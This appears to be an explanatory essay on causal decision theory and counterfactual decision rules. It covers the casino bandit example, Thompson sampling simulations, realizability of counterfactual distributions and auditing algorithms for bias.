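Stern justifies the remedy by drawing on the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held that a deliberating agent treats its present choice as irrelevant to whatever it regards as settled. Usually only past events are settled. A crystal ball also settles part of the future, so the agent must treat its choice as irrelevant to that part.

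Stern's remedy is for the agent to choose as though its door will fall from some cause unrelated to both the kick and the burglar. The agent has no reason to believe this, and Stern does not ask it to. He concedes that choosing this way departs from the standard Bayesian rule of conditioning on one's evidence and could be the start of a new argument against CDT. He takes no position on whether refraining is the right choice.

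In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern adds that an agent has no genuine choice if it is certain that the foreseen event will result from the choice it is now making. Gallow had applied the remedy to such cases, but Stern replies that what the agent does in them does not matter. The theory then gives no advice to an agent that may still feel it has to decide.

The same pattern occurs in real data. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoked have a lower death rate than those whose mothers did not. The other causes of low birth weight are more dangerous than smoking, and a mother's smoking makes those causes a less likely explanation. A pregnant woman who somehow foresaw a low birth weight, and conditioned on it, would see smoking as good news about her baby. But smoking would not remove a genetic condition the baby already had.

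### A checklist for using do(a)

Before modelling a choice as do(a), an agent or analyst can ask these questions:

1. What sets the act? It should be the agent's decision, or something the agent controls, such as an order or a randomising device. A random twitch does not qualify.
2. Does anything that influences the decision also influence the outcome by another route? If not, as when a coin toss assigns treatments, do(a) is the right model. If so, and the agent can observe that influence, it should calculate the effect of do(a) given what it observes. If the agent cannot observe it, do(a) still gives the effect of imposing the act, but EDT and CDT disagree about whether that effect should guide the choice.
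3. Does the decision affect the outcome other than through the act? A physician who overrides her usual judgement may also monitor the patient more closely. The model then needs a separate arrow for the monitoring.
4. Is the agent sure of the causal model? If not, it should calculate E[U | do(a)] in each model it considers possible and average the results, using the same credences for every act.
5. Does the agent have evidence about an effect of the act? If that effect has no other cause that bears on the outcome, the agent can intervene in the model first and then condition on the evidence. If it has one, as with the fallen door, conditioning may make the act look useful when it is not.
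6. Does E[U | A=a] favor the same act as E[U | do(a)]? If it does, the agent can choose without settling whether its decision is an intervention.

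## Using the agent's own inclination as evidence

An agent that is about to light a cigarette already knows something about itself. If the lesion makes people inclined to smoke, the inclination is evidence of the lesion before the agent has done anything. The counterfactual rule takes this evidence into account and then judges each act by its effects. An agent follows it in four steps:

1. It notices its inclination x'.
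2. It holds back.
3. For every available act x, including x' itself, it estimates E[Y_x | X=x'], the expected outcome of x for units with that inclination.
4. It performs the act with the highest estimate.

Suppose everyone in the smoking lesion's records followed their inclination. People inclined to smoke then have a cancer risk of 0.50 and people inclined to abstain have a risk of 0.20, whatever they end up doing. The expected utilities are:

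| Inclination | Smoking | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| To smoke | −40 | −50 |
| To abstain | −10 | −20 |

The counterfactual rule compares the two figures in the agent's own row, so it recommends smoking in both cases, by a margin of 10. The observational rule conditions on the act finally performed. In the records, the people who abstained were also inclined to abstain, so this rule compares figures from different rows, −40 and −20.

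An agent that follows EDT and has noticed its own inclination can condition on it too. The inclination then plays the same role as the craving in the tickle defence, so EDT also recommends smoking unless something else links the final choice to the lesion.

### The casino

In the smoking lesion, the interventional rule gives the same advice without looking at inclinations. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (2015), devised a case in which it gives no useful advice at all. A casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. Its owners have found that two facts together predict which one a gambler will choose: whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machine's lights are blinking. Gamblers do not realise that either fact influences them. The owners install machines that detect drunkenness and adjust their payouts. The four situations are equally likely:

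| Gambler | Lights | Inclination | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who follow their inclinations win with probability (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15. Gamblers who always play M1 win with probability (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30. Always playing M2 gives the same probability, so tossing a coin between the machines does too. Gamblers who always go against their inclinations win with probability (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45.

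The law in this story requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors pay randomly chosen customers to play a randomly chosen machine, find a rate of exactly 30%, and are satisfied. Ordinary customers, however, win half as often.

Neither kind of data gives a reason to prefer one machine. The observational rule compares 0.15 with 0.15, and the interventional rule compares 0.30 with 0.30. The difference appears only when the calculation separates gamblers by inclination:

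| Inclination | Playing M1 | Playing M2 |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| M2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl called the counterfactual rule the regret decision criterion because the agent asks before acting whether it would regret following its intuition. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee now call it the counterfactual decision criterion. The figures in the table are closely related to what statisticians call the effect of treatment on the treated, which is the difference an act makes among those who would naturally perform it. For people inclined to play M1, playing M1 instead of M2 lowers the chance of winning from 0.45 to 0.15, an effect of −0.30.

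### What the simulations tested

A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options, or "arms", with unknown payouts. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl first ran several standard bandit algorithms on the casino. None did better than choosing by coin toss, however long it ran, because these algorithms learn each machine's interventional payout, and the two machines' interventional payouts are equal.

They then compared three versions of Thompson sampling, in which an agent keeps a probability distribution over each arm's payout rate, draws one rate from each distribution and plays the arm with the highest draw. The standard version ignored inclinations. The second kept a separate set of distributions for each inclination. The third, causal Thompson sampling, did the same but started with the observed payout rates of people who followed their inclinations. It also reduced the weight of whichever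 arm currently looked worse.

Each run lasted 1,000 rounds, and the results are averages over 1,000 runs. Regret here means the winnings lost compared with a player who can see both hidden facts and always picks the better machine.

The second simulation changed the payouts so that the rules disagree. People who naturally choose M1 win 40% of the time, and people who naturally choose M2 win 15% of the time. Under intervention, M1 wins 35% of the time and M2 wins 37.5%. The observational rule therefore selects M1, and the interventional rule selects M2. People inclined towards M1 would win 60% of the time on M2, and people inclined towards M2 would win 30% of the time on M1, so going against inclination is best for everyone and wins 45% of the time overall.

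| Version of Thompson sampling | Regret in the casino | Regret with the changed payouts |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores inclinations | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Separates rounds by inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal | 0.94 | 4.71 |

The standard version's regret in the casino matches the value calculated from the payout table, 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 per round, or 150 over 1,000 rounds. Separating rounds by inclination accounts for 93% of the total improvement in the casino and 89% in the other simulation. The rest comes from the causal version's head start and its weighting of the arms, which help it learn faster but do not change what it is learning.

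Both simulations also suit the method unusually well, because the best strategy in each is always to do the opposite of what the agent is inclined to do. In an environment where inclinations carry no information, separating the rounds by inclination would only leave fewer observations for each estimate.

### Why the rule cannot do worse

With correct estimates, the counterfactual rule does at least as well on average as the natural policy and as any single intervention. Let V be its expected outcome:

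V = Σ_x' P(x') × max_x E[Y_x | X=x'].

To compare it with an intervention that sets the act to a for everyone, take one inclination x' at a time. The best act for that group is at least as good as a, so max_x E[Y_x | X=x'] ≥ E[Y_a | X=x']. Averaging over the groups gives

V ≥ Σ_x' P(x') × E[Y_a | X=x'] = E[Y_a] = E[Y | do(a)].

For the natural policy, the argument uses consistency, the principle that setting an act to the value it would have had anyway changes nothing. Consistency implies that E[Y_x' | X=x'] = E[Y | X=x']. The best act for each group is at least as good as the inclination itself, so

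V ≥ Σ_x' P(x') × E[Y | X=x'] = E[Y].

In *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024) prove both results for agents that also have information such as a patient's age and test results. They call the resulting policy "superoptimal" because it can outperform the best policy based on that information alone. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee extend the comparison with interventions to cover sequences of decisions.

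The rule improves on the best single intervention only if the best act depends on the agent's inclination. Without confounding it doesn't, because the inclination is independent of the outcome each act would produce. Stensrud and colleagues point out that an improvement over the best policy that ignores inclinations is therefore evidence of confounding.

Confounding does not guarantee an improvement, however. In the clinic, the rule only matches do(X=0), with a recovery rate of 0.4. This holds for every value between 0 and 0.4 that Park and Lee allow for the harm from treatment 1, because no patient does better with that treatment. In the drug and hypertension example, the rule beats the best single intervention but only equals the physicians' own practice, while in the casino it beats both.

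The proof assumes correct estimates, which are harder to get than for the interventional rule because with k acts the agent must estimate k² averages instead of k. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee give a learning algorithm whose total regret over T rounds grows no faster than a constant times k√(T log T), so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. An algorithm that ignores inclinations can keep losing the same amount in every round, as the standard version of Thompson sampling did in the casino.

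### The formula for two acts

If there are only two acts, an analyst can fill in the table of payouts by inclination without anyone ever recording an inclination. It is enough to have an experiment that randomised the act and a passive record of people from the same population. Let x be one act and x' the other. The experimental average for x is a mixture of two groups:

E[Y | do(x)] = E[Y_x | X=x] × P(x) + E[Y_x | X=x'] × P(x').

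Consistency allows the analyst to replace E[Y_x | X=x] with the observed average E[Y | X=x]. Solving for the remaining unknown gives

E[Y_x | X=x'] = (E[Y | do(x)] − E[Y | X=x] × P(x)) / P(x').

In the casino, half the gamblers are inclined towards each machine, so the chance of winning on M2 for someone inclined to play M1 is (0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.45, as in the table. In the clinic, the formula gives (0.4 − 0 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5 for treatment 0 among patients whose physicians would choose treatment 1, which matches the earlier calculation.

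Stensrud and colleagues derive a shortcut from this formula. An agent inclined towards x' should switch to x exactly when E[Y | do(x)] is greater than E[Y], the average outcome when everyone follows their inclination. Casino customers average 0.15 and either machine yields 0.30 under intervention, so they should all switch. In the drug and hypertension example, the physicians' practice does better than either uniform policy, so nobody should switch.

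The two sets of data must describe the same population. If the inspectors had recruited unusually lucky customers and found a rate of 0.70 for M2, the formula would have produced (0.70 − 0.075) / 0.5 = 1.25, which cannot be a probability. Smaller mismatches would give a wrong answer that looks plausible. No experiment is necessary if passive data and a causal graph identify E[Y | do(x)].

### More than two acts

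The same method fails with three machines. Suppose a third of gamblers are inclined towards each, those who naturally choose M1 win at a rate of 0.15, and M1 wins at a rate of 0.30 under intervention. Then

0.30 = (0.15 + E[Y_M1 | X=M2] + E[Y_M1 | X=M3]) / 3,

so the two unknown rates add up to 0.75. Each could be 0.375, or one could be 0.75 and the other 0. An agent inclined towards M2 can't tell whether M1 would be excellent or hopeless for it.

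With k acts, there are k(k − 1) unknown averages for acts that go against an inclination, but the experiment supplies only k equations, so the numbers match only when k = 2. Knowledge of the causal graph can sometimes supply the missing information, and *Effects of Treatment on the Treated* gives graphical conditions under which it does when the act is a single variable.

The general solution is what Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl call intention-specific randomisation. The experimenter interrupts each agent just before it acts, records what it was about to do and then assigns an act at random. An ordinary randomised trial does not record this inclination. The average outcome among agents with inclination x' and assigned act x estimates E[Y_x | X=x'].

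Medical researchers already do something similar. In the modern form of a patient preference trial, participants state which treatment they prefer before researchers assign them to treatment, control or a third group whose members receive what they asked for. Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking a physician whether they would transfer a patient to intensive care and recording the answer with the patient's other data.

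### Is an inclination just another context variable?

If an agent can record its inclination as it would a patient's age, the counterfactual rule may be the interventional rule with one more piece of information. A reviewer of *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* raised this objection in a review published by NIPS, a machine-learning conference, writing that the problem is "just" a contextual bandit, in which the agent receives some information before each choice. The authors agreed that contextual bandit algorithms can solve the problem and said that treating intent as a context is the essence of their proposal.

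Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee still see a difference in meaning between an inclination and a context such as the weather. The weather is the same variable whether or not anyone intervenes. An inclination is the value the act would have had without an intervention, and an ordinary intervention replaces that value.

The relation is clearer in a model that separates the inclination X' from the act X. Arrows run from the hidden causes to X' and the outcome Y, and from X to Y. In the natural system, X copies X'. The quantity E[Y | do(X=x), X'=x'] in this larger model equals E[Y_x | X=x'] in the original, and the same experiment measures both. The first expression belongs to layer 2 of the causal hierarchy and the second to layer 3, so the layer of a question depends on which variables the model contains.

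For decision theory, the objection succeeds. A causal decision theorist who notices an inclination should update on it before comparing acts. In Lewis's version of CDT, the casino's four situations are the dependency hypotheses. A gambler inclined towards M1 gives probability 1/2 to "sober, lights off" and 1/2 to "drunk, lights blinking", and calculates expected payoffs of 0.15 for M1 and 0.45 for M2. So CDT recommends the counterfactual rule to an agent with this evidence. That rule outperforms the interventional rule in the casino only when an agent using the interventional rule ignores its inclination.

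The inclination is nevertheless an unusual context. People normally act on their inclinations, so passive records of what they did also show what they were inclined to do. These records give the averages for acts that match the inclination, and causal Thompson sampling starts from those averages. When there are only two acts, adding data from a standard experiment gives the averages for acts that go against the inclination. The same data could not give these averages for a context that nobody had recorded.

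### Misreported and changing inclinations

Suppose a casino employee asks gamblers which machine they are about to play and sends them to the other one. If a share r of the answers are true, and errors are unrelated to everything else, the gamblers win at a rate of 0.45r + 0.15(1 − r). This rate is 0.42 when 90% of the answers are true. It falls to 0.30 when half are true, the same rate as if the gamblers chose a machine by coin toss.

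Errors in reported inclinations also remove part of the guarantee. An agent that correctly estimates outcomes for each reported inclination will still do at least as well as the best single intervention. But it may do worse than the natural policy, because people left alone act on their real inclinations. If physicians' reports in the drug and hypertension example were uninformative, the best available policy would be to withhold the drug from everyone, and survival would be 0.40, compared with 0.44 if nobody interfered.

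Such errors are likely when an algorithm makes the decisions. Laurendeau, Sarvet and Stensrud (2026), in *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes*, argue that people who cannot enforce their choice have little reason to state it or even think about it, especially after the algorithm has overruled them several times. As a remedy for sequential decisions, they propose an initiation regime, in which people make the decisions until the algorithm first overrides one, at a point that can differ from patient to patient. The algorithm then makes all later decisions, and people are no longer asked what they would have preferred.

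Until then, the recorded inclinations are mostly choices that people have carried out. The best initiation regime does at least as well as leaving every decision to people, and at least as well as the best algorithm that uses only the patient's recorded history. Laurendeau and colleagues illustrate the method with a trial of 630 patients with chronic back pain, in which researchers randomised treatment at the start and again three months later. An initiation regime could follow the physician's initial choice and intervene at three months. The trial did not record what physicians would have recommended, so finding the best such regime would require more data from ordinary practice.

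An inclination can also change because the agent knows about the rule. Suppose a gambler who is about to play M1 learns that gamblers about to play M1 win three times as often on M2. She is now about to play M2, but gamblers about to play M2 win three times as often on M1, so she seems to have a reason to switch again, and so on without end. The reply to the NIPS reviewers mentions that Pearl had presented a "paradox of inevitable regret" in 2013.

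The payout table removes the difficulty in her case. If she is sober and the lights are off, M2 wins half the time and M1 a tenth of the time, however often she changes her mind. The figure of 0.45 is for people whose inclination came from whether they were drunk and whether the lights were on. Her new inclination came from reading the figures, so she no longer belongs to that group. She should apply the rule once, to her original inclination.

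Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee count only an agent's final choice as its natural inclination, noting that it may change its mind several times while deliberating. This works if the agent interrupts itself at the same stage of deliberation as the people in the data, but fails if the figures become common knowledge and change what people are inclined to do. If every gambler came to favour the machine they used to avoid, going against inclination would win only 15% of the time, and gamblers who relied on the old estimates would do worse than those who ignored them.

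### People who cannot be overruled

So far the agent has always been able to carry out the act that the rule selects, but an algorithm that advises patients or physicians often cannot make them follow its advice. Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) note in *Compliance-Aware Bandits* that about half of patients with chronic illnesses do not take their prescribed medication. The researchers object that the data for the counterfactual rule may never become available, because overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical.

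With two options, treatment and no treatment, they distinguish four kinds of patient: those who always take the treatment, those who never do, those who follow the advice and those who do the opposite. The algorithm observes what a patient did only after giving its advice, and this does not fully reveal the patient's type, because someone who takes a recommended treatment might have taken it anyway.

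An algorithm that learns from the treatments people actually took can end up recommending a harmful one. Suppose rich patients are healthier and always take a treatment, while poor patients take it only when advised to. The treatment lowers everyone's wellbeing by 0.25, from 1 to 0.75 for the rich and from 0 to −0.25 for the poor. If more than a quarter of patients are rich, average wellbeing is positive among those who take the treatment and 0 among those who don't. The algorithm will then keep recommending the treatment, which harms the poor patients who take it only because of that advice.

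A safer method counts the recommendation as the act, so the algorithm learns the effect of advising each treatment. Standard guarantees for bandit algorithms then apply, although patients who ignore the advice shrink the measured differences between treatments. Della Penna and colleagues combine this method with others that use compliance data, and let the algorithm learn which works best. In simulations based on a large stroke trial, their best combination produced 9.2 more survivors than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance. This gain is small, and it is measured against other methods of advising patients. None of these algorithms can learn what would happen if patients who never follow advice did follow it.

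### Autonomy against optimality

Even when overruling people is acceptable, the counterfactual rule has another drawback, because someone has to supply the inclination each time. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee describe this as a trade-off between optimality and autonomy. A system that follows the counterfactual rule may perform better than one that sets acts by intervention, but it needs a human operator's judgement even after it has finished learning, while the other system can run without an operator.

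They propose hybrid policies as a compromise. At each step, the system looks at the current state of its environment and decides whether to ask what the human intends to do. If it asks, it uses the answer to help choose an act. Otherwise it chooses from the state alone. A budget δ limits the share of time in which it may ask. A self-driving car, for example, might consult the driver for at most 10% of the journey.

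In the casino, a system that asked in a share δ of rounds would win at a rate of 0.30 + 0.15δ, or 0.315 with a budget of 10%. The system cannot tell the rounds apart, so it cannot save its questions for those where they matter most. It can do this in environments whose state varies, but finding the best hybrid policy then becomes a difficult optimisation problem, for which Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee use approximate methods. In their simulation, a budget of 10% improved little on full autonomy, 90% came close to the unrestricted counterfactual policy, and 50% fell in between.

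They conclude that human intuition should stay "in the loop" as long as the human has access to information about the task. The condition needs to be stricter. The human must know, or unknowingly respond to, something the system cannot observe and that changes which act is best. In the casino, a system that could detect both drunkenness and blinking lights would always pick the better machine and win 45% of the time without asking anyone. In the clinic, the physicians know the patients' ages and the system does not, but the system loses nothing by giving everyone treatment 0.

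## Testing whether a counterfactual rule can be carried out

An agent can learn the averages it needs for the counterfactual rule by recording what people are about to do and then assigning their acts at random. Other counterfactual quantities are harder to learn. For example, the clinic's equations imply that patients who received treatment 1 and did not recover would have had a recovery rate of 0.2 with treatment 0. Researchers could not measure that rate directly, because by the time they know a patient belongs to this group, the patient has already had treatment 1.

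Raghavan and Bareinboim made this difference precise in 2025 by defining realizability. A distribution is realizable if an experimenter can draw random samples from it by performing physical actions on real units. Whether a distribution is realizable depends on the causal graph and the available actions, and the same procedure must work in every model that fits the graph.

### Sampling and calculating

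Realizability is about what an experimenter can sample, while identifiability is about what an analyst can calculate from the available data and the causal graph. If a researcher can only observe, the cancer risk given by the front-door formula is identifiable but not realizable.

Conversely, in the casino with three machines, passive records and an ordinary experiment do not determine the payout of M1 for people inclined towards M2, but staff can sample this payout directly by recording people's inclinations before assigning machines at random.

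### What an experimenter can do to one unit

Raghavan and Bareinboim allow four physical actions:

- Select a unit at random from the population, without replacement.
- Read a variable, which means recording the value that the unit's own mechanism produced.
- Randomise a variable by replacing its natural mechanism with a random device. This is what happens in an ordinary trial, and it erases the unit's natural decision.
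- Randomise only the value that chosen effects of a variable receive. The variable keeps its natural value, and its other effects still respond to that value.

The fourth action is called counterfactual randomisation. The other three are enough to sample any distribution in the observational and interventional layers.

All four actions are limited because a unit can pass through each causal mechanism at most once. For example, a patient who has taken one drug might take an antidote and then try a second drug, but by then the patient's body may have developed a tolerance. The second attempt is in effect an experiment on a new unit, whose background variables are unknown.

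### The CTF-REALIZE algorithm

CTF-REALIZE takes a target distribution, a causal graph and a list of available actions. It either produces a sample or reports failure. A potential response such as W_t, the value W would take if T were set to t, imposes three requirements:

1. Each direct effect of T that leads to W must receive the value t.
2. All other causes of W must pass on their natural values along the paths to W.
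3. The experimenter must not overwrite W itself.

The algorithm goes through the variables in causal order and collects what the target's responses require of each one. It reports failure if two responses require the same mechanism to receive different inputs, or if a necessary action is missing from the list. Otherwise the experimenter randomises and reads the variables in that order. If the random device produces a value other than the required one, the experimenter discards the unit and selects another. The remaining units have the same distribution they would have had if the experimenter had fixed the value directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that the algorithm returns a sample exactly when the distribution is realizable.

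Three targets show how it works in a graph like the clinic's, where X affects Y and the two share a hidden cause.

The counterfactual rule uses the distribution P(Y_x, X), which requires Y to receive x while X keeps its natural value. Recording the physician's intended treatment before randomising meets both requirements. If the list includes only ordinary randomisation, the algorithm fails, because randomising replaces the physician's choice without recording it.

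**P(Y_x, X, Y)** also includes the outcome under the natural choice. Y's mechanism would have to receive x for one outcome and the natural value of X for the other. These inputs are the same for patients who would have received x anyway but differ for the rest, so the algorithm fails. The clinic's figure of 0.2, a probability of sufficiency in Pearl's terms, comes from this distribution.

P(Y_x, Y_x'), which pairs a unit's outcomes under two different acts, fails the test in every graph where X affects Y. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, a name from Paul Holland's 1986 work. They often assume it, but Raghavan and Bareinboim derive it from the rule that a unit passes through each mechanism only once.

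### A shortcut using the causal graph

A quicker test is available when the experimenter has the greatest possible control and can separately randomise the value that each effect of each variable receives. The experimenter lists every response in the target distribution along with its causal ancestors, and labels each with the interventions that reach it. The distribution is realizable exactly when no variable appears on the list with two different labels, such as once with its natural value and once under do(t).

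Raghavan and Bareinboim apply the test to P(Z_x, W_t) in two graphs. In the first, T affects A, A affects both W and Z, and X affects Z. Suppose T is the dose of a drug, A its concentration in the blood, W the patient's pain, Z the patient's blood pressure and X the salt in the patient's diet. The target combines blood pressure under a chosen diet and the natural dose with pain under a chosen dose. The list is

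Z_x, A, T, W_t, A_t.

A appears twice, once with its natural value and once with its value under do(t). The rule fails the test because a patient cannot have two blood concentrations at the same time.

The second graph leaves out A, so T affects W and Z directly. Suppose T is now the name on a college application, W the admissions decision, Z the scholarship decision and X a reference letter that only the scholarship office sees. An experimenter can change the name on the admissions office's copy and leave the scholarship office's copy alone. The list Z_x, T, W_t has no repetition, so the distribution is realizable.

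An analyst could turn the first graph into the second by leaving out the blood concentration, but this would not let experimenters do anything new. The dose would still affect pain and blood pressure through the same bloodstream.

The fundamental problem of causal inference does not settle either case, because it concerns two versions of the same outcome. The outcomes here are different variables, and the answer depends on whether they share a mechanism that would need two inputs.

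### Recolouring a car in the footage

Counterfactual randomisation is possible in two situations. In one, units reveal their natural decision before the experimenter overrides it, as the casino's customers could. In the other, there is a counterfactual mediator, which is a variable that carries all the information about a cause to one of its effects and that the experimenter can alter.

Raghavan and Bareinboim illustrate this with an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic-camera footage. Government auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. A car's colour could affect the ticket indirectly, because pedestrians and other drivers may react to a red car in ways that change its speed. It could also have a direct effect if colour and speeding were correlated in the system's training footage. The auditors want to measure the direct effect, which for red rather than blue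 is

P(ticket if seen as red, at the speed it would have if blue) − P(ticket if blue).

An experiment that randomly assigns cars to drivers yields the second term but not the first, because a car that is actually red also moves through traffic as a red car would. Adjusting for speed does not solve this problem, since hidden factors such as obstacles on the road may affect both speed and the system's decision.

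The auditors can instead film a blue car and recolour it in the footage. The car was driven as a blue car, so it has the speed that the first term requires, and only the ticketing system receives the colour red. No hidden cause links the car's colour to its speed or to the ticket in this example, so the result for blue cars also holds for cars in general. If the system issued tickets for 10% of the original clips and 16% of the recoloured ones, the direct effect would be 6 percentage points.

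The pixels count as a counterfactual mediator only if they uniquely reveal the car's colour and the system responds to nothing else about them, including traces of the editing. In their 2024 report, Raghavan and Bareinboim suggest recolouring a car, restoring its original colour and checking that the decision stays the same. This check could miss a trace that appears when the auditors recolour a blue car red and disappears when they restore the blue, so passing it is only partial evidence.

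### Two names on one application

An experimenter with a separate mediator for each effect can give those effects different values at the same time. In another example from Raghavan and Bareinboim, a college uses one model to screen applicants for admission and another for scholarships. The college wants to know whether applicants of one race who pass the admissions screening but are refused a scholarship would still have been refused if the scholarship model had treated them as members of another race.

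This requires the distribution P(Y_x, Z_x'), where Y is the admissions decision, Z is the scholarship decision, and x and x' are two races. An ordinary experiment puts the same name on both copies of an application, so it never shows the two decisions under different races. The college can get the distribution by putting a name typical of one race on the admissions copy and a name typical of another on the scholarship copy.

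In 1,000 simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained the models with a penalty for unfairness based only on ordinary experiments. Nearly half of the models still had an unfairness score above 5% on the counterfactual measure. When the penalty used the counterfactual measure, the models nearly always met the requirement.

The method assumes that a name conveys race and nothing else that matters to the models. If names also suggest social class, the experiment will mix the two effects. Raghavan and Bareinboim call these assumptions strong and would leave out ambiguous names such as John and Jane. If several details of an application jointly convey race, the experimenter has to change them all at once.

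The method also depends on a correct graph. If the admissions decision influenced the scholarship decision, a new name on the admissions copy would affect both, and the scholarship decision would no longer be the one the college wanted to observe. CTF-REALIZE cannot detect such an error because it takes the graph as given.

### Looking at the advertisements first

Being able to randomise twice can also improve an agent's own choices. Raghavan and Bareinboim describe a woman who decides every evening whether to use a social media platform on her desktop or her phone. She wants to stay within a daily time limit. The platform tracks whether she is tired, distracted or hungry and uses this information to keep her online. She does not realise that tiredness and distraction determine which device she is inclined to use.

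All combinations of the three hidden facts are equally likely. Averaging the outcomes in the Raghavan and Bareinboim report over tiredness and distraction gives her chance of staying within the limit:

| Evening | Follows her inclination | Goes against it |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Hungry | 0.75 | 0.65 |

If she follows her inclination every evening, she succeeds 65% of the time. Choosing a device by coin toss, or always using the same one, raises this to 70%. If she records her inclination and applies the counterfactual rule, she goes against her inclination every evening and succeeds 75% of the time. She would do even better by going against it only when she is not hungry, but she does not know that hunger matters.

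The platform's advertisements give her the missing information. When she logs in on her desktop, she sees food delivery ads if she is hungry and ads for a streaming service if she is not. On her phone, the ads are reversed. She can note her inclination, log in briefly on one device to see the ads, and then choose a device for the evening. If she checks on her desktop, she should follow her inclination after food ads and go against it after streaming ads. Her success rate is then (0.85 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.80.

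| Strategy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Natural policy | 0.65 |
| Intervention on the device | 0.70 |
| Inclination recorded | 0.75 |
| Inclination recorded and ads checked on a chosen device | 0.80 |

The last strategy uses P(Y_x, X, D_x''), where D is the type of ad and x'' is the device she uses to check it. The distribution passes the graphical test because Y, X and D each appear only once. The strategy assumes that the brief login does not itself tempt her to stay online.

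A distribution that included the ads on both devices would contain D twice and fail the test. Raghavan and Bareinboim use this kind of restriction to prove that the strategy is optimal for a class of bandit problems with a decision, a reward, possibly some context, and another effect of the decision that shares hidden causes with the reward. An agent can follow a rule only if the relevant distribution is realizable and the information arrives before the act. That excludes any rule based on the outcome of the present choice, so the agent does not have to search every conceivable counterfactual for a better strategy.

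### Why a contextual learner did worse

Raghavan and Bareinboim tested the strategies with versions of Thompson sampling, averaging the results over 200 runs of 2,000 rounds each. The version that recorded the inclination and checked the ads had the lowest regret. None of the others became better at choosing the best device as the rounds went on. More practice would not have helped them, because at these success rates a learner that finds the best single device still loses 0.10 per round compared with the best strategy, or 200 over a run. One that learns the best device for each inclination loses 0.05 per round, or 100 over a run.

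One unsuccessful version, a contextual learner, treated both the inclination and the ad as ordinary context. Raghavan and Bareinboim attribute its much higher regret to ignoring the counterfactual relationship between the variables. According to the 2024 report, the device used to check the ads was random, and the context contained only the inclination and the ad. If the device changes from round to round and the learner does not record it, streaming ads are as likely on hungry evenings as on others. The ad then gives no information about hunger, and the learner cannot do better than 0.75.

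A contextual learner that also recorded the device would have enough information to reach 0.80. The best strategy's long-run advantage therefore comes from choosing and remembering how the ad came about, which a contextual learner could also do. As with inclinations, a causal decision theorist could accept this strategy as ordinary use of the available evidence.

Another simulation in the Raghavan and Bareinboim report supports this reading. A drug court assigns offenders to counselling or peer support to prevent reoffending within three months. The judge's own decisions succeed in 35% of cases, compared with 60% for the best single treatment. The counterfactual rule achieves 75% by following the judge for high-risk offenders and doing the opposite for the others. A contextual learner that received the risk score and the judge's intended decision had all the relevant information and found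 this rule, though it needed about 200 more rounds than a version that started from past records.

### Calculating more from counterfactual data

An experimenter can also use counterfactual data to calculate quantities that nobody has sampled. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) give an algorithm that splits the target quantity into factors according to which variables share hidden causes, then tries to calculate each factor from the available data. They prove that it finds a formula whenever the graph and the data determine the answer. Earlier algorithms with this guarantee worked only with data from passive observation and ordinary experiments.

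They also prove that quantities outside "layer 2.5" of the causal hierarchy are never identifiable from data inside it, whatever the graph. Yang and Bareinboim had earlier defined this layer as the distributions that an experimenter with every possible form of counterfactual randomisation could sample. In the lower layers, by contrast, passive data are sometimes enough to determine the effect of an intervention. If a counterfactual fails the graphical test, researchers cannot determine it from any combination of other experiments unless they add assumptions about the form of the equations.

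Data can still narrow the range of possible answers. Take the patients in the clinic who received treatment 1 and did not recover, and suppose researchers want to know how many would have recovered with treatment 0. Among all patients whose physicians would choose treatment 1, a share of 0.5 would recover with treatment 0, and 0.625 do not recover with treatment 1. These two groups must overlap by at least 0.5 + 0.625 − 1 = 0.125 and can overlap by at most 0.5. Dividing by 0.625 gives

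0.2 ≤ P(Y_0=1 | X=1, Y=0) ≤ 0.8.

The true value is 0.2, at the lower end. Researchers could calculate it exactly if they knew that everyone who recovers with treatment 1 would also recover with treatment 0. The share who recover only with treatment 0 would then be 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.125, and 0.125 / 0.625 = 0.2. The theorem allows additional assumptions of this kind.

Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that bounds of this form are at least as narrow as the ones they derive from passive and ordinary experimental data. In the clinic, the latter would run from 0 to 0.8. But recording inclinations can narrow the bounds only if there are three or more acts. With only two acts, the formula from the previous section already gives the figure of 0.5 without counterfactual randomisation.

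They also simulated a version of the speeding-ticket example with three car colours, using 10,000 samples from each distribution. With counterfactual data, the range of possible values for the direct-effect term that combines two colours shrank to the term's true value, 0.686. The range for the probability that a car with a known colour and ticket decision would have received a ticket in another colour also narrowed, but not to a single value.

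### When utility depends on both outcomes

The rules discussed so far depend only on the average outcome of each act, which agents can estimate without observing two outcomes for the same person. But some agents care about the pair of outcomes a person would have under different acts. For instance, a clinic with few counsellors might want to help people who will recover only with counselling and avoid spending time on those who would recover anyway.

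Raghavan and Bareinboim simulate a programme for treating addiction in which the benefit of counselling depends on this distinction. Participants may recover with or without counselling, only with it, only without it, or not at all. No experiment reveals which of these types a participant is, so the programme can only calculate bounds on the benefit.

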